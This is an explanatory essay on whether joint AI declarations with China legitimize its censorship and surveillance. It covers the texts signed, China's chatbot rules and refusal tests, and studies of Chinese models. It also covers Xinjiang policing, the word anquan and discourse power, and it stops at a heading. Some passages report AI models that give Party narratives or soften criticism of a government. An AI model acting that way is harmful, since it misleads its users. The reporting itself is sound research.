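# Does signing AI declarations with China legitimize censorship and surveillance?

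## What has been signed with China on AI, and what do China's own AI rules require?

Since 2023, democratic governments have repeatedly joined China in adopting international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Critics object that each text lends respectability to a government that requires chatbots to follow Communist Party positions and whose police use AI to watch ethnic minorities.

The objection is that a shared text legitimizes a government's repressive rules or practices, making them more accepted than they would otherwise be. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, comes close to this objection in China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington. She grants that Beijing's AI documents are full of platitudes but thinks they do harm anyway, because they get other countries used to a model in which state authority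 comes first and individual rights barely figure. Judging the objection requires knowing what governments have signed and what Chinese rules make AI companies do.

### What it means to join a text

A joint declaration is a non-binding text that two or more governments adopt together. Typically, the host of a summit circulates a draft, delegations remove or soften what they cannot accept, and the host publishes the result with a list of who joined. No court can enforce the declaration, and no inspectors check compliance. "Co-signing" loosely means joining that list, and it covers acts that differ more than news reports suggest.

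Strictly speaking, signing means that an official puts their name to the document. A treaty legally binds a state that signs and then ratifies it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but China took no part in negotiating it and, as Wang points out, did not sign it. None of the texts in the table below is a treaty. Signing a declaration is a political promise, and a government that breaks it loses at most some reputation.

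Endorsing a declaration is less formal than signing one. A government asks the host to add it to the list, sometimes days or months after the summit, and there is no ceremony. The list at the end of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is even less formal. It appears under the words "The countries represented were" and doesn't mention signatories. The hosts still presented the result as an agreement, and the UK government's press release (2023) called it a world first.

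At the United Nations General Assembly, a state can co-sponsor a draft resolution, which means putting its name to the draft and vouching for the whole text. It can also join consensus, which only requires not objecting when the president asks for objections. A state with reservations can give an explanation of position, stating how it reads the text or what it does not accept, or it can formally dissociate itself from a named paragraph while letting the whole text pass. Under the UN Charter, Assembly resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations. Wording that states repeat for decades can become evidence of customary international law, but two resolutions from a single year are far too few to do so.

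Finally, governments sometimes issue parallel statements. Each government reports the same understanding in its own words, so there is no common document to sign.

### The main texts since 2023

| Text | Date | Host or sponsor | Who joined | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; New Zealand in October 2024 | Safety of the most capable AI |
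| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | United States | Consensus; more than 120 co-sponsors, including China | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development |
| France-China joint statement | May 2024 | France | France and China | AI and global governance |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 | July 2024 | China | Consensus, with US support; more than 140 co-sponsors | Helping poorer countries build AI capacity |
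| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries and organizations, including China; not the US or the UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | India | 91 countries and organizations, including China, the US and the UK | Access to AI and its economic benefits |
| US-China agreement to hold talks | May 2026 | China | US and China | A dialogue on AI governance |
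| US-China understanding | September 2026 | United States | US and China, in parallel statements | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook | November 2026 | China | 21 Asia-Pacific economies, by consensus | Trade and growth, with a passage on AI |
| US-China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | China | US and China, on the US account | Human involvement in military decisions |

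The US and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though published counts of its endorsers differ. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organizations, including the US and China. The official list, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU, and the UN's agricultural development fund. China is number 15 and the US number 86. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), India's technology ministry counted 88 endorsers on February 21 and then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it must date from between the counts of 88 and 91. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and Myanmar also endorsed the declaration,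 which suggests that this sort of endorsement commits a country to little.

APEC is the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose members include the US, Japan, Australia and China. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), from China's state news agency, records that the leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook on November 19. Accounts differ considerably on how much it says about AI. The Chinese outlet City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) presents it as a joint declaration with a four-year roadmap covering AI governance, but notes that the framework is voluntary. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) counts 23 points and reports that, on AI, the document only praises APEC's efforts to move discussions forward. The article also notes that the leaders called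 the document an "Outlook", whereas most recent summits produced a "joint declaration". The Chinese state outlet Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) calls it a Leaders' Declaration. The Russian magazine Profile's *Декларация саммита АТЭС не упоминает украинский конфликт и ситуацию вокруг Ирана* (2026) reports that the leaders also approved a separate statement on using AI and other new technologies for employment.

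The US-China understandings are less detailed on paper. After President Trump's state visit in May, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Trade negotiators then set it up during talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent established the dialogue and have already held a first session, with the next due before the end of November.

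At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments published nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted together. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Xinhua's bulletin, *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", though the ministry didn't adopt that wording. Because each government issued its own statement, neither had to accept the other's vocabulary.

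The November understanding is even less well documented. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, so its terms rest on his account.

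### What Chinese rules require of a chatbot

China's main rules for systems like ChatGPT are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company builds and uses only internally.

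Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The list by itself would be uncontroversial almost anywhere, but the bans that follow it are much more specific. A service may not generate material that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, damages the national image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence that bans this political dissent also bans material that nearly every country restricts, such as terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, and "false and harmful" information.

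The rest of Article 4 is more ordinary. It has clauses to prevent discrimination, protect intellectual property and privacy, and make output more accurate and transparent.

These rules are too broad for an engineer to build from. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a more specific technical document, TC260-003, which divides the risks of generative AI into 31 items and sets numerical tests. The first group of items is titled "content that violates core socialist values" and consists mostly of the bans in Article 4. In practice, a developer demonstrates loyalty to the twelve values by showing that the model avoids a list of forbidden outputs. These requirements are content control, meaning rules and technical measures that stop an AI system from producing politically forbidden material or steer it to approved positions.

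Take one question that falls foul of all this: how many people did the army kill around Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989?

The rules first restrict training data. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a sample of 4,000 items and a blacklist for any source in which more than 5% of items contain "illegal and negative" information. In the 2024 document, these are separate checks. The 5% limit applies to each source. After the developer assembles the full collection, human reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly selected items, and at least 96% must pass. An archive of overseas Chinese dissident writing would fail the source check. A large foreign news site might pass because most of its articles have nothing to do with China, and some accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would then get through. The developer must also filter the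 data with a keyword list, which should contain at least 10,000 terms.

If the model has learned what happened anyway, the second barrier is refusal testing. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and tests it on at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions tested.

The standard also prevents developers from meeting that target by making the model refuse anything political. It requires a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The refusal rate on these may not exceed 5%, or 15 refusals in 300. A further test draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 and requires acceptable answers to 90%. I think the combination matters more than any one number, because it requires the model to refuse questions about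 June 4 while still giving fluent, acceptable answers about the Party that ordered the crackdown.

The third barrier is a filing requirement. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a public registry in which a model must appear before launch. The company hands over its keyword list and test questions, and officials also test the model with their own questions. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had cleared 302 services this way.

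After launch, the standard directs developers to suspend users who repeatedly try to draw out forbidden answers. Someone who keeps rephrasing the question about 1989 to get around the refusal can therefore lose access.

Later rules have mostly extended this system. TC260's document became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. In September 2025 Chinese authorities released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, it lists threats to "ideological safety" among the risks of AI and treats non-interference in a country's political system as part of trustworthy AI. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised penalties under the Cybersecurity Law.

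Some of China's AI rules serve purposes other than keeping the Party in power. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible mark and one in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty, also because people want to know when a picture is fake. But the Chinese metadata must identify the service provider and include a reference number for the content, which could also help officials trace a satirical video they dislike.

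China's rules also protect minors. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to keep children from becoming dependent on chatbots, an aim with supporters in every democracy. The regulator's December 2025 draft on human-like chatbots went further, calling for a special mode for minors and reminders to take a break after two hours of use. The same draft called for training data in line with core socialist values. Wong and Fedasiuk, who criticize China's approach, also list preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism and cybercrime among the aims that the United States shares.

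### How much Chinese models censor

Researchers put the same questions to Chinese and American models and found a large difference in the answers, which suggests that China's rules affect its AI products.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when answering in English, where the available training text is far more varied. This suggests that the censorship comes from how developers tuned the models, not just from training on Chinese internet text that censors had already cleaned. Several of the models tested are now old, so the rates may differ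 for current ones.

Other tests give very different percentages, mainly because they use different questions. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing AI, wrote 1,360 prompts on subjects it expected to be sensitive in China. DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85% of them. That figure measures how reliably the model avoids known taboos and should not be read as the share of all political questions it leaves unanswered.

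Refusals are also easier to count than fluent answers that adopt the Party's framing, which give users no sign that anything is missing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models in its comparison. This result deserves some caution because the US government competes with China in AI, but it is consistent with the academic work.

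The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that someone runs in Nairobi or Berlin. They can still affect users there, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, for anyone to download. Wong and Fedasiuk write that copies run locally keep reflecting the political content of their training data even after researchers strip out the basic filters. Wang cites work by the China Media Project, a research group, on a Ugandan local-language chatbot built from Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. This single case doesn't show how common such behavior is. It matters for third countries, the states that are neither China nor a democratic co-signer and that may copy AI rules from either, because a government there might welcome a chatbot that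 softens criticism of it.

### Surveillance of minorities

The best-documented case of automated surveillance in China comes from Xinjiang, the northwestern region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police's mobile app and reverse-engineered it with a German security firm. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the resulting report, describes how the app directed officers toward 36 types of people. People could fall under suspicion for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, or having little to do with their neighbors. Officers also checked phones for any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

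In 2020 the organization followed this with a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, whom the platform had flagged. Most had done nothing illegal. The list links the software to detentions, which analysis of an app alone could not do.

This evidence is limited because it describes the system around 2018, before today's language models, and much of what the analysts reconstructed looks like if-then rules with little machine learning. For more recent practice, Wang relies on a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank with funding from Australia's defense department. The institute concluded that China is using language models for minority languages to deepen surveillance and control of ethnic minorities, at home and abroad. Models that read Uyghur or Tibetan let the state monitor text in those languages despite a long-standing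 shortage of officials who can read them.

The Interim Measures, China's chatbot rules, govern only services offered to the public, so they do not cover systems that the police build for their own use.

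## How could a shared signature make repressive AI rules more acceptable?

A signature in Paris or New Delhi does not alter a police database in Xinjiang or remove a term from a Chinese developer's keyword list. If it makes China's AI rules more accepted, it does so through people who hear of it, draw a conclusion and then behave differently. Critics usually pack all of this into the word "legitimize". Unpacked, the argument has five steps:

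1. A democracy signs a text with China, or joins it in some looser way.
2. Some audience notices.
3. That audience reads the signature as approval of more than the text contains.
4. Its view of China's AI rules becomes more favorable.
5. Someone acts differently as a result. An official copies a rule, say, or a campaigner gives up.

Normally the harm stops if any one step fails.

### What legitimacy means

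Political scientists mostly use "legitimacy" in a descriptive sense that goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. A rule is legitimate to the extent that people believe it is rightful, and whether they are correct is a separate question for moral philosophy. Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution, and contrasts this with complying out of fear of punishment or self-interest.

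Compliance with a rule is easier to observe than belief in it. An engineer in Hangzhou who trains a model to refuse questions about June 4 may think the rule is right. But the regulator will not clear the service otherwise, and her employer wants the Chinese market, so we can't infer much about her opinion from her behavior. Similarly, if a ministry in another country adopts a keyword filter because a Chinese vendor bundles it with cheap equipment, China's model has spread without becoming any more legitimate.

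Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organizations, gave the classic explanation of how a non-binding text could affect belief in 1966. He argued that governments care about collective approval, and that they fight hard over UN resolutions with no legal force because those resolutions grant or withhold it. If he was right, the fact that a declaration is non-binding is a weak defense of it.

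### Where the steps can fail

Governments often commit to less than they appear to, because joining consensus or issuing a parallel statement is a weaker commitment than signing. Outsiders rarely know these distinctions, though, so the weaker forms only partly protect a government from seeming to endorse repressive AI rules.

The second step can happen even if few people read declarations, because an audience can notice a signature without reading the text. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, gave a related reason to doubt that declarations matter. After the Paris summit, he said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that he had attended many government events that ended in warm words, and that the ones that mattered produced institutions and money. But signatures can still draw attention. News about the Paris statement was mostly about who had not signed it, according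 to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Someone who knows only the list of names has to guess what the signatories endorsed, which makes the next step more likely.

The best reply to that next step is that signing a statement with an adversary is not praise. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi issued a joint statement that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, and few readers would take it as approval of Chinese internet law. The reply is weaker when the text's subject is closer to that of the repressive rules. A text about nuclear launch decisions has no overlap with censorship, but one about "safe" AI or "harmful" information uses the same terms under which Chinese officials censor.

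At the fourth step, defenders can point out that China's rules are older than the declarations. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm and itself a critic of engagement, traced the sequence in 2023: high-level AI governance documents from 2017, rules on online algorithms in 2020 and 2021, and a 2022 regulation on synthetic media that requires the "correct political direction". The rules on generative AI followed in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley Declaration. So no joint declaration on the list caused Beijing to adopt content control, but critics can still make the weaker objection that signatures make existing rules look more normal to other people. The timing also offers defenders little evidence that the declarations made China's rules less restrictive. China's standards committee published a draft of its refusal tests in October 2023, shortly before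 Bletchley, and still issued the final version in February 2024, nearly four months after the summit.

As for the last step, people can change their minds without acting on it. Budgets, security services and vendors also influence the officials who write AI laws, so a somewhat warmer opinion of Beijing may not change any of their decisions.

### Approval of the government, of its rules, or of its words

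Critics tend to merge three claims about how a signature affects observers. Suppose Canada and China jointly call on AI companies to test whether their models help people make pathogens. An observer might conclude that Beijing is a responsible power, or that China's AI regulations are sensible. Or the observer might form no opinion of either but start using the statement's wording.

People could take a shared signature as general approval of the government, but this effect is the least specific to AI. State visits and trade deals also make a government look respectable, and Trump and Xi's exchange of visits in 2026 didn't depend on an AI text. One more document probably adds little respectability when leaders already meet, and more when a government has few other partners.

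The five steps describe approval of the AI rules, which requires the most of the audience. People must know that China has such rules, connect them with a document that may not mention them, and revise their opinion.

Much less has to happen for vocabulary to be accepted. Diplomats like to reuse "agreed language", meaning wording from an earlier international text, because reopening it is difficult. A delegate can copy a phrase from one resolution to the next without thinking better of China, so the fourth step isn't needed. This makes the claim about vocabulary harder to dismiss than the other two. A shared phrase does most harm when the signatories mean different things by it, and they do mean different things by the central term in this field.

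### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) translates both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal from Wuhan University's school of cybersecurity, explains why this bothers engineers. Roughly, safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that outside threats do to the system. A self-driving car that brakes too late because its sensors are poor has a safety problem. If it brakes too late because a hacker planted a false software update, the problem starts as one of security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both.

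Zhao opens with the British institute that tests advanced AI models. In February 2025 the UK government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, to signal more work on national security and crime. The change is lost in the customary Chinese translation, which uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Zhao wants technical writers to use *anbao* for "security", but would leave the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

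In official Chinese usage, *anquan*, the noun in the Chinese term for "AI safety", also has a political meaning. *Zhengzhi anquan*, "political security", refers to the survival of Communist Party rule and of the socialist system. In the official English summary that China Daily (2025) carried, a May 2025 government white paper on national security calls the people's security the "ultimate goal" and political security the "fundamental task".

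*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of policy language in the US, the EU and China, lists the term among the most frequent and most connected in Chinese AI policy texts, with 196 appearances. The paper translates it simply as "safety", which illustrates how easily a translation can omit its other meanings.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) shows how shared safety language can hide political censorship. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, took the pledge as evidence that developers in both countries agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. But ten of the companies had also contributed to a Chinese standard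 that lists violations of core socialist values first among *anquan* risks. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write sample test questions for it. In those questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

The researchers then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programs and praised the government's cultural work instead. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. These answers show that a company can pledge "AI safety" abroad and meet a very different standard, also called "AI safety," at home, although a few questions to three chatbots cannot establish how often this happens.

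The word *anquan* covers political control, but it also covers the dangers that Western scientists worry about. Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, argues that Chinese policy documents increasingly use it for those dangers too. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) analyzed, includes catastrophic risks. The word's breadth may even help Chinese scientists, who can raise loss of control over AI as part of something the Party already treats as a priority. The English term "national security" is similarly broad. The ambiguity seems to matter most where a text calls for "safe AI" without naming the dangers, since readers won't take *anquan* to mean the suppression of dissent in a sentence about pathogens.

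### Who might be persuaded, and of what

Chinese state media report agreements with democracies prominently, so citizens are likely to hear about them. A person who learns that Britain and China agree on *anquan* for AI could reasonably suppose that British chatbots follow rules similar to China's, and censors remove much of the material that would correct the mistake.

It is less clear what such a person would then do. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes how little room people still have to act. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned against a national internet ID. Censors deleted her posts, and her social media account was suspended. If foreign signatures have an effect here, they probably discourage the few people like Lao, who can no longer argue that other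 countries reject what Beijing is doing.

Any effect of a shared signature on public acceptance would be very hard to detect, because people who believe in the rules and people who have learned to keep quiet would look much the same. Wang warns against taking public acceptance at face value where the state censors criticism. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, but the question was about the technology, not the rules.

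Critics worry most about how a shared signature will influence officials in third countries. Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the British parliament who favored a tougher line on Beijing, predicted in 2023 that open and closed societies would compete for "countries in the middle", and named India as one. These officials are the foreign audience most likely to notice a signature, since most of their governments have joined the same texts. But they are also among the least likely to misread it, because they or their colleagues attended the negotiations and know how little the texts endorse.

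A signature can still help such an official without changing anyone's mind. A minister who already wants a chatbot that avoids criticizing the president could use China's rules as a template, then point to a declaration that the UK and France also signed and tell the opposition that everyone agrees AI must be safe. This is not legitimacy in Hurd's sense, because nobody's belief about China has changed, but it makes repression a little easier. The harm would count against signing only if the minister would have hesitated without the declaration.

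Other motives probably influence governments more than a shared signature does. In more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting on AI governance, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most other groups put safety first. Governments that prioritize capacity-building may find Chinese models and training more persuasive than any declaration. They can also study China's rules directly. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a 2026 online discussion, argued that China can show other governments which regulatory tools work, even if their goals differ.

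Unlike the other audiences, members of UN and standards bodies read texts closely for a living, so the risk there lies in vocabulary. If a phrase enters a resolution, delegates can cite it for years, and engineers who draft a technical standard may have to define "safe" in measurable terms. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts regime security above human wellbeing and may spread as Beijing promotes its standards abroad.

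Air Street Press offers the most detailed precedents, all from before Bletchley. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, the Chinese company Huawei promoted a new internet protocol that would have let network operators inspect and block traffic. China also backed a former Huawei executive for the agency's top post in 2022. By the same account, many such efforts failed because democracies rallied against them. Democracies therefore have reason to take wording and votes seriously, but the ITU record doesn't suggest that merely taking part in a process with China gets Beijing what it wants. Other delegations can also use agreed language against Beijing, for example by quoting the call for "human rights-based" AI in the Paris statement, which China signed.

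The public in the signing democracy has the most access to contrary information. A British voter who sees Chinese officials at Bletchley Park might conclude that Beijing is a normal partner on technology and care less about Chinese cameras in public buildings. But the invitation also provoked a public row in which a former prime minister's remarks about Chinese oppression made the news. Some voters probably heard about AI surveillance in China for the first time because of the summit. The same government was also removing Huawei equipment from the 5G network, so sharing a summit with Beijing evidently did not oblige it to relax its restrictions on Chinese technology.

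### What the named critics object to

Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as UK prime minister, wrote to him in October 2023 asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the Bletchley summit. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports her view that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions and attack freedom and democracy. In extracts published in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she says Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control". She wanted Britain to work with allies instead.

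Truss objected to engaging with China at all. Her main practical argument, made a week before the declaration appeared, was that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything the summit agreed. That is an argument about futility, and it even weakens the claim that signing legitimizes China's conduct. If reasonable people expect China to ignore the text, they should not treat its signature as evidence of good conduct. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, came closer to an argument about reputation when he complained that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak".

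Sunak answered that no serious AI strategy was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He planned to keep Chinese officials out of the summit's second day, which he reserved for like-minded countries. Seely worried about the countries in the middle but supported the invitation because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, added that China's attendance would help Britain assert itself in AI governance. So both China and Britain gained prestige, and a host that wants a "world first" has its own reason to overlook the drawbacks.

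Air Street Press also opposed inviting China and wanted a forum of like-minded nations. It made the legitimization argument more directly than Truss did, claiming that Beijing takes every opportunity to "legitimise and export its model of domestic repression". It cited the World Internet Conference, which China set up to promote state control of the internet. At the first conference, the organizers slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and gave them until 8 a.m. to suggest changes. The episode suggests that Beijing wanted foreign names on the text enough to try to rush delegates into agreeing, but it is weaker evidence about a declaration that London drafts and negotiates for weeks.

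At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes is never worthwhile in the long term, though TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing* notes that he did not name China. The examples CBS News quotes are surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, cheap technology with heavy state subsidies, so his warning was mainly about buying from such regimes and depending on them. A year later, his government endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, and within months it had agreed to talks with Beijing.

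Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, takes a very different position from Truss. Writing in Lawfare in June 2026, she calls some cooperation with China necessary because of the dangers of military escalation, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. She objects to negotiators treating Beijing's priorities as though they were everything that people in China care about. She argues that this risks reinforcing the system that silences everyone else. On her account, the harm begins during negotiations, when Western officials forget the people who aren't represented, so it can occur even if no audience is misled.

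The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group based in New York, discussed Wang's article a week later. It urged "clear-eyed caution" in AI cooperation and insisted that guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression (HRF, 2026). Because the foundation draws on Wang's reasoning, its statement adds institutional support for her position more than new evidence.

None of these critics mainly objects to the signature itself. Truss and Air Street Press would have kept China from attending, and no wording of a declaration would have satisfied Truss. Wang and the Human Rights Foundation would let democracies negotiate as long as they keep repression in mind, and a carefully worded text could probably satisfy them.

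### Why the UK and the US did not sign in Paris

The Paris summit is a weak test of the objection, because the two democracies that refused to sign a statement China signed did so mostly for other reasons.

The British government explained at the time why it did not sign the declaration, and repeated that explanation to Parliament. *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (Twycross, 2025), a minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords, states that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The letter does not mention China. The UK signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

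Some observers doubted the British government's explanation for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought the UK was aligning itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied following the US, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The skeptics suspected that the government wanted to please Trump rather than to avoid endorsing Chinese censorship.

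The US gave no official reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS wrote that American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. China's presence may also have been a factor, given Vance's remarks about authoritarian regimes, but most of his speech attacked excessive regulation, much of it European.

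As far as the public record goes, concern about legitimizing China therefore explains little of why the US and UK didn't sign in Paris. Beijing also still had a story to tell without their signatures. *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, counted China among 61 signatories and put the two absent democracies in the headline.

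## How does Beijing turn foreign endorsements into influence?

Chinese officials say quite openly that they want other governments to use China's terms and to agree with China in public. CGTN's count of signatories in Paris is a small example. Officials call the ability to set the words and concepts others use to discuss an issue *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power". China has pursued it at the UN for much longer than it has proposed rules for AI. The UN record suggests that Chinese diplomats are good at getting their wording into texts but less good at keeping it there. It is much harder to find governments that changed a policy because of that wording.

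### What Chinese officials mean by discourse power

The Chinese term, *huayu quan*, is ambiguous. *Huayu* means speech or discourse, and *quan* can be short for either of two words pronounced *quanli*, one meaning "right" and the other "power". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, documents both readings. If *quan* means "right", China is asking for a fair hearing in a conversation that the West dominates. If it means "power", China wants to dominate that conversation instead. Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued for "power" in the Central Party School's newspaper in 2017, on the grounds that China already has the right to speak and now needs to be stronger at it.

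Chinese academics seem to have started using the term "discourse power" in the late 1990s, and its use grew quickly between 2004 and 2010. Party leaders became more interested in 2008, when foreign critics condemned China's handling of unrest in Tibet. According to the China Media Project, officials and communications scholars increasingly attributed foreign criticism on human rights to China's weak discourse power. By this reasoning, criticism of repression is a communications problem that foreign endorsement can solve without any change in policy, which is roughly what critics of joint declarations fear.

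Xi Jinping adopted the term "discourse power" early. At a 2013 national propaganda conference, he complained that major Western media controlled world opinion and told officials to "tell China's story well" and strengthen the country's discourse power abroad. In 2016 he described competition over cybersecurity as partly a contest for discourse power. By 2022 he wanted China's discourse power to match its overall national strength, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive Power*.

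Officials apply the idea to technical rules as well as to media. DigiChina quotes Wang Xiujun, then deputy head of China's internet regulator, telling a 2016 meeting of the TC260 committee that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". TC260 published the refusal tests for chatbots in 2024.

Writers disagree on whether this is a working strategy. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022) treats it as one, with published goals and a plan for reaching them. In this account, the Party wants a consensus around an alternative international order that puts state sovereignty above civil liberties. Chen's *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party language, defines the term more broadly to cover setting political and economic agendas and shaping world opinion.

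Some Chinese officials have been very confident about China's prospects. He Yiting, then a senior official at the Central Party School, wrote in 2017 that China would soon return to the global summit of discourse power (China Media Project, 2017). A commentary in the South China Morning Post was more skeptical, saying that China has no trouble speaking but questioning whether anyone listens. A commentary in The Japan Times (2021) argued that foreigners underrate China's progress. It pointed to that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, where "ecological civilization", a slogan closely linked to Xi, came up in many discussions.

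These writers mostly agree that Beijing is trying to turn foreign endorsements into influence, but they disagree about what it gains. The best place to look for an answer is the phrase that Chinese diplomats have promoted hardest.

### From a leader's speech to a UN resolution

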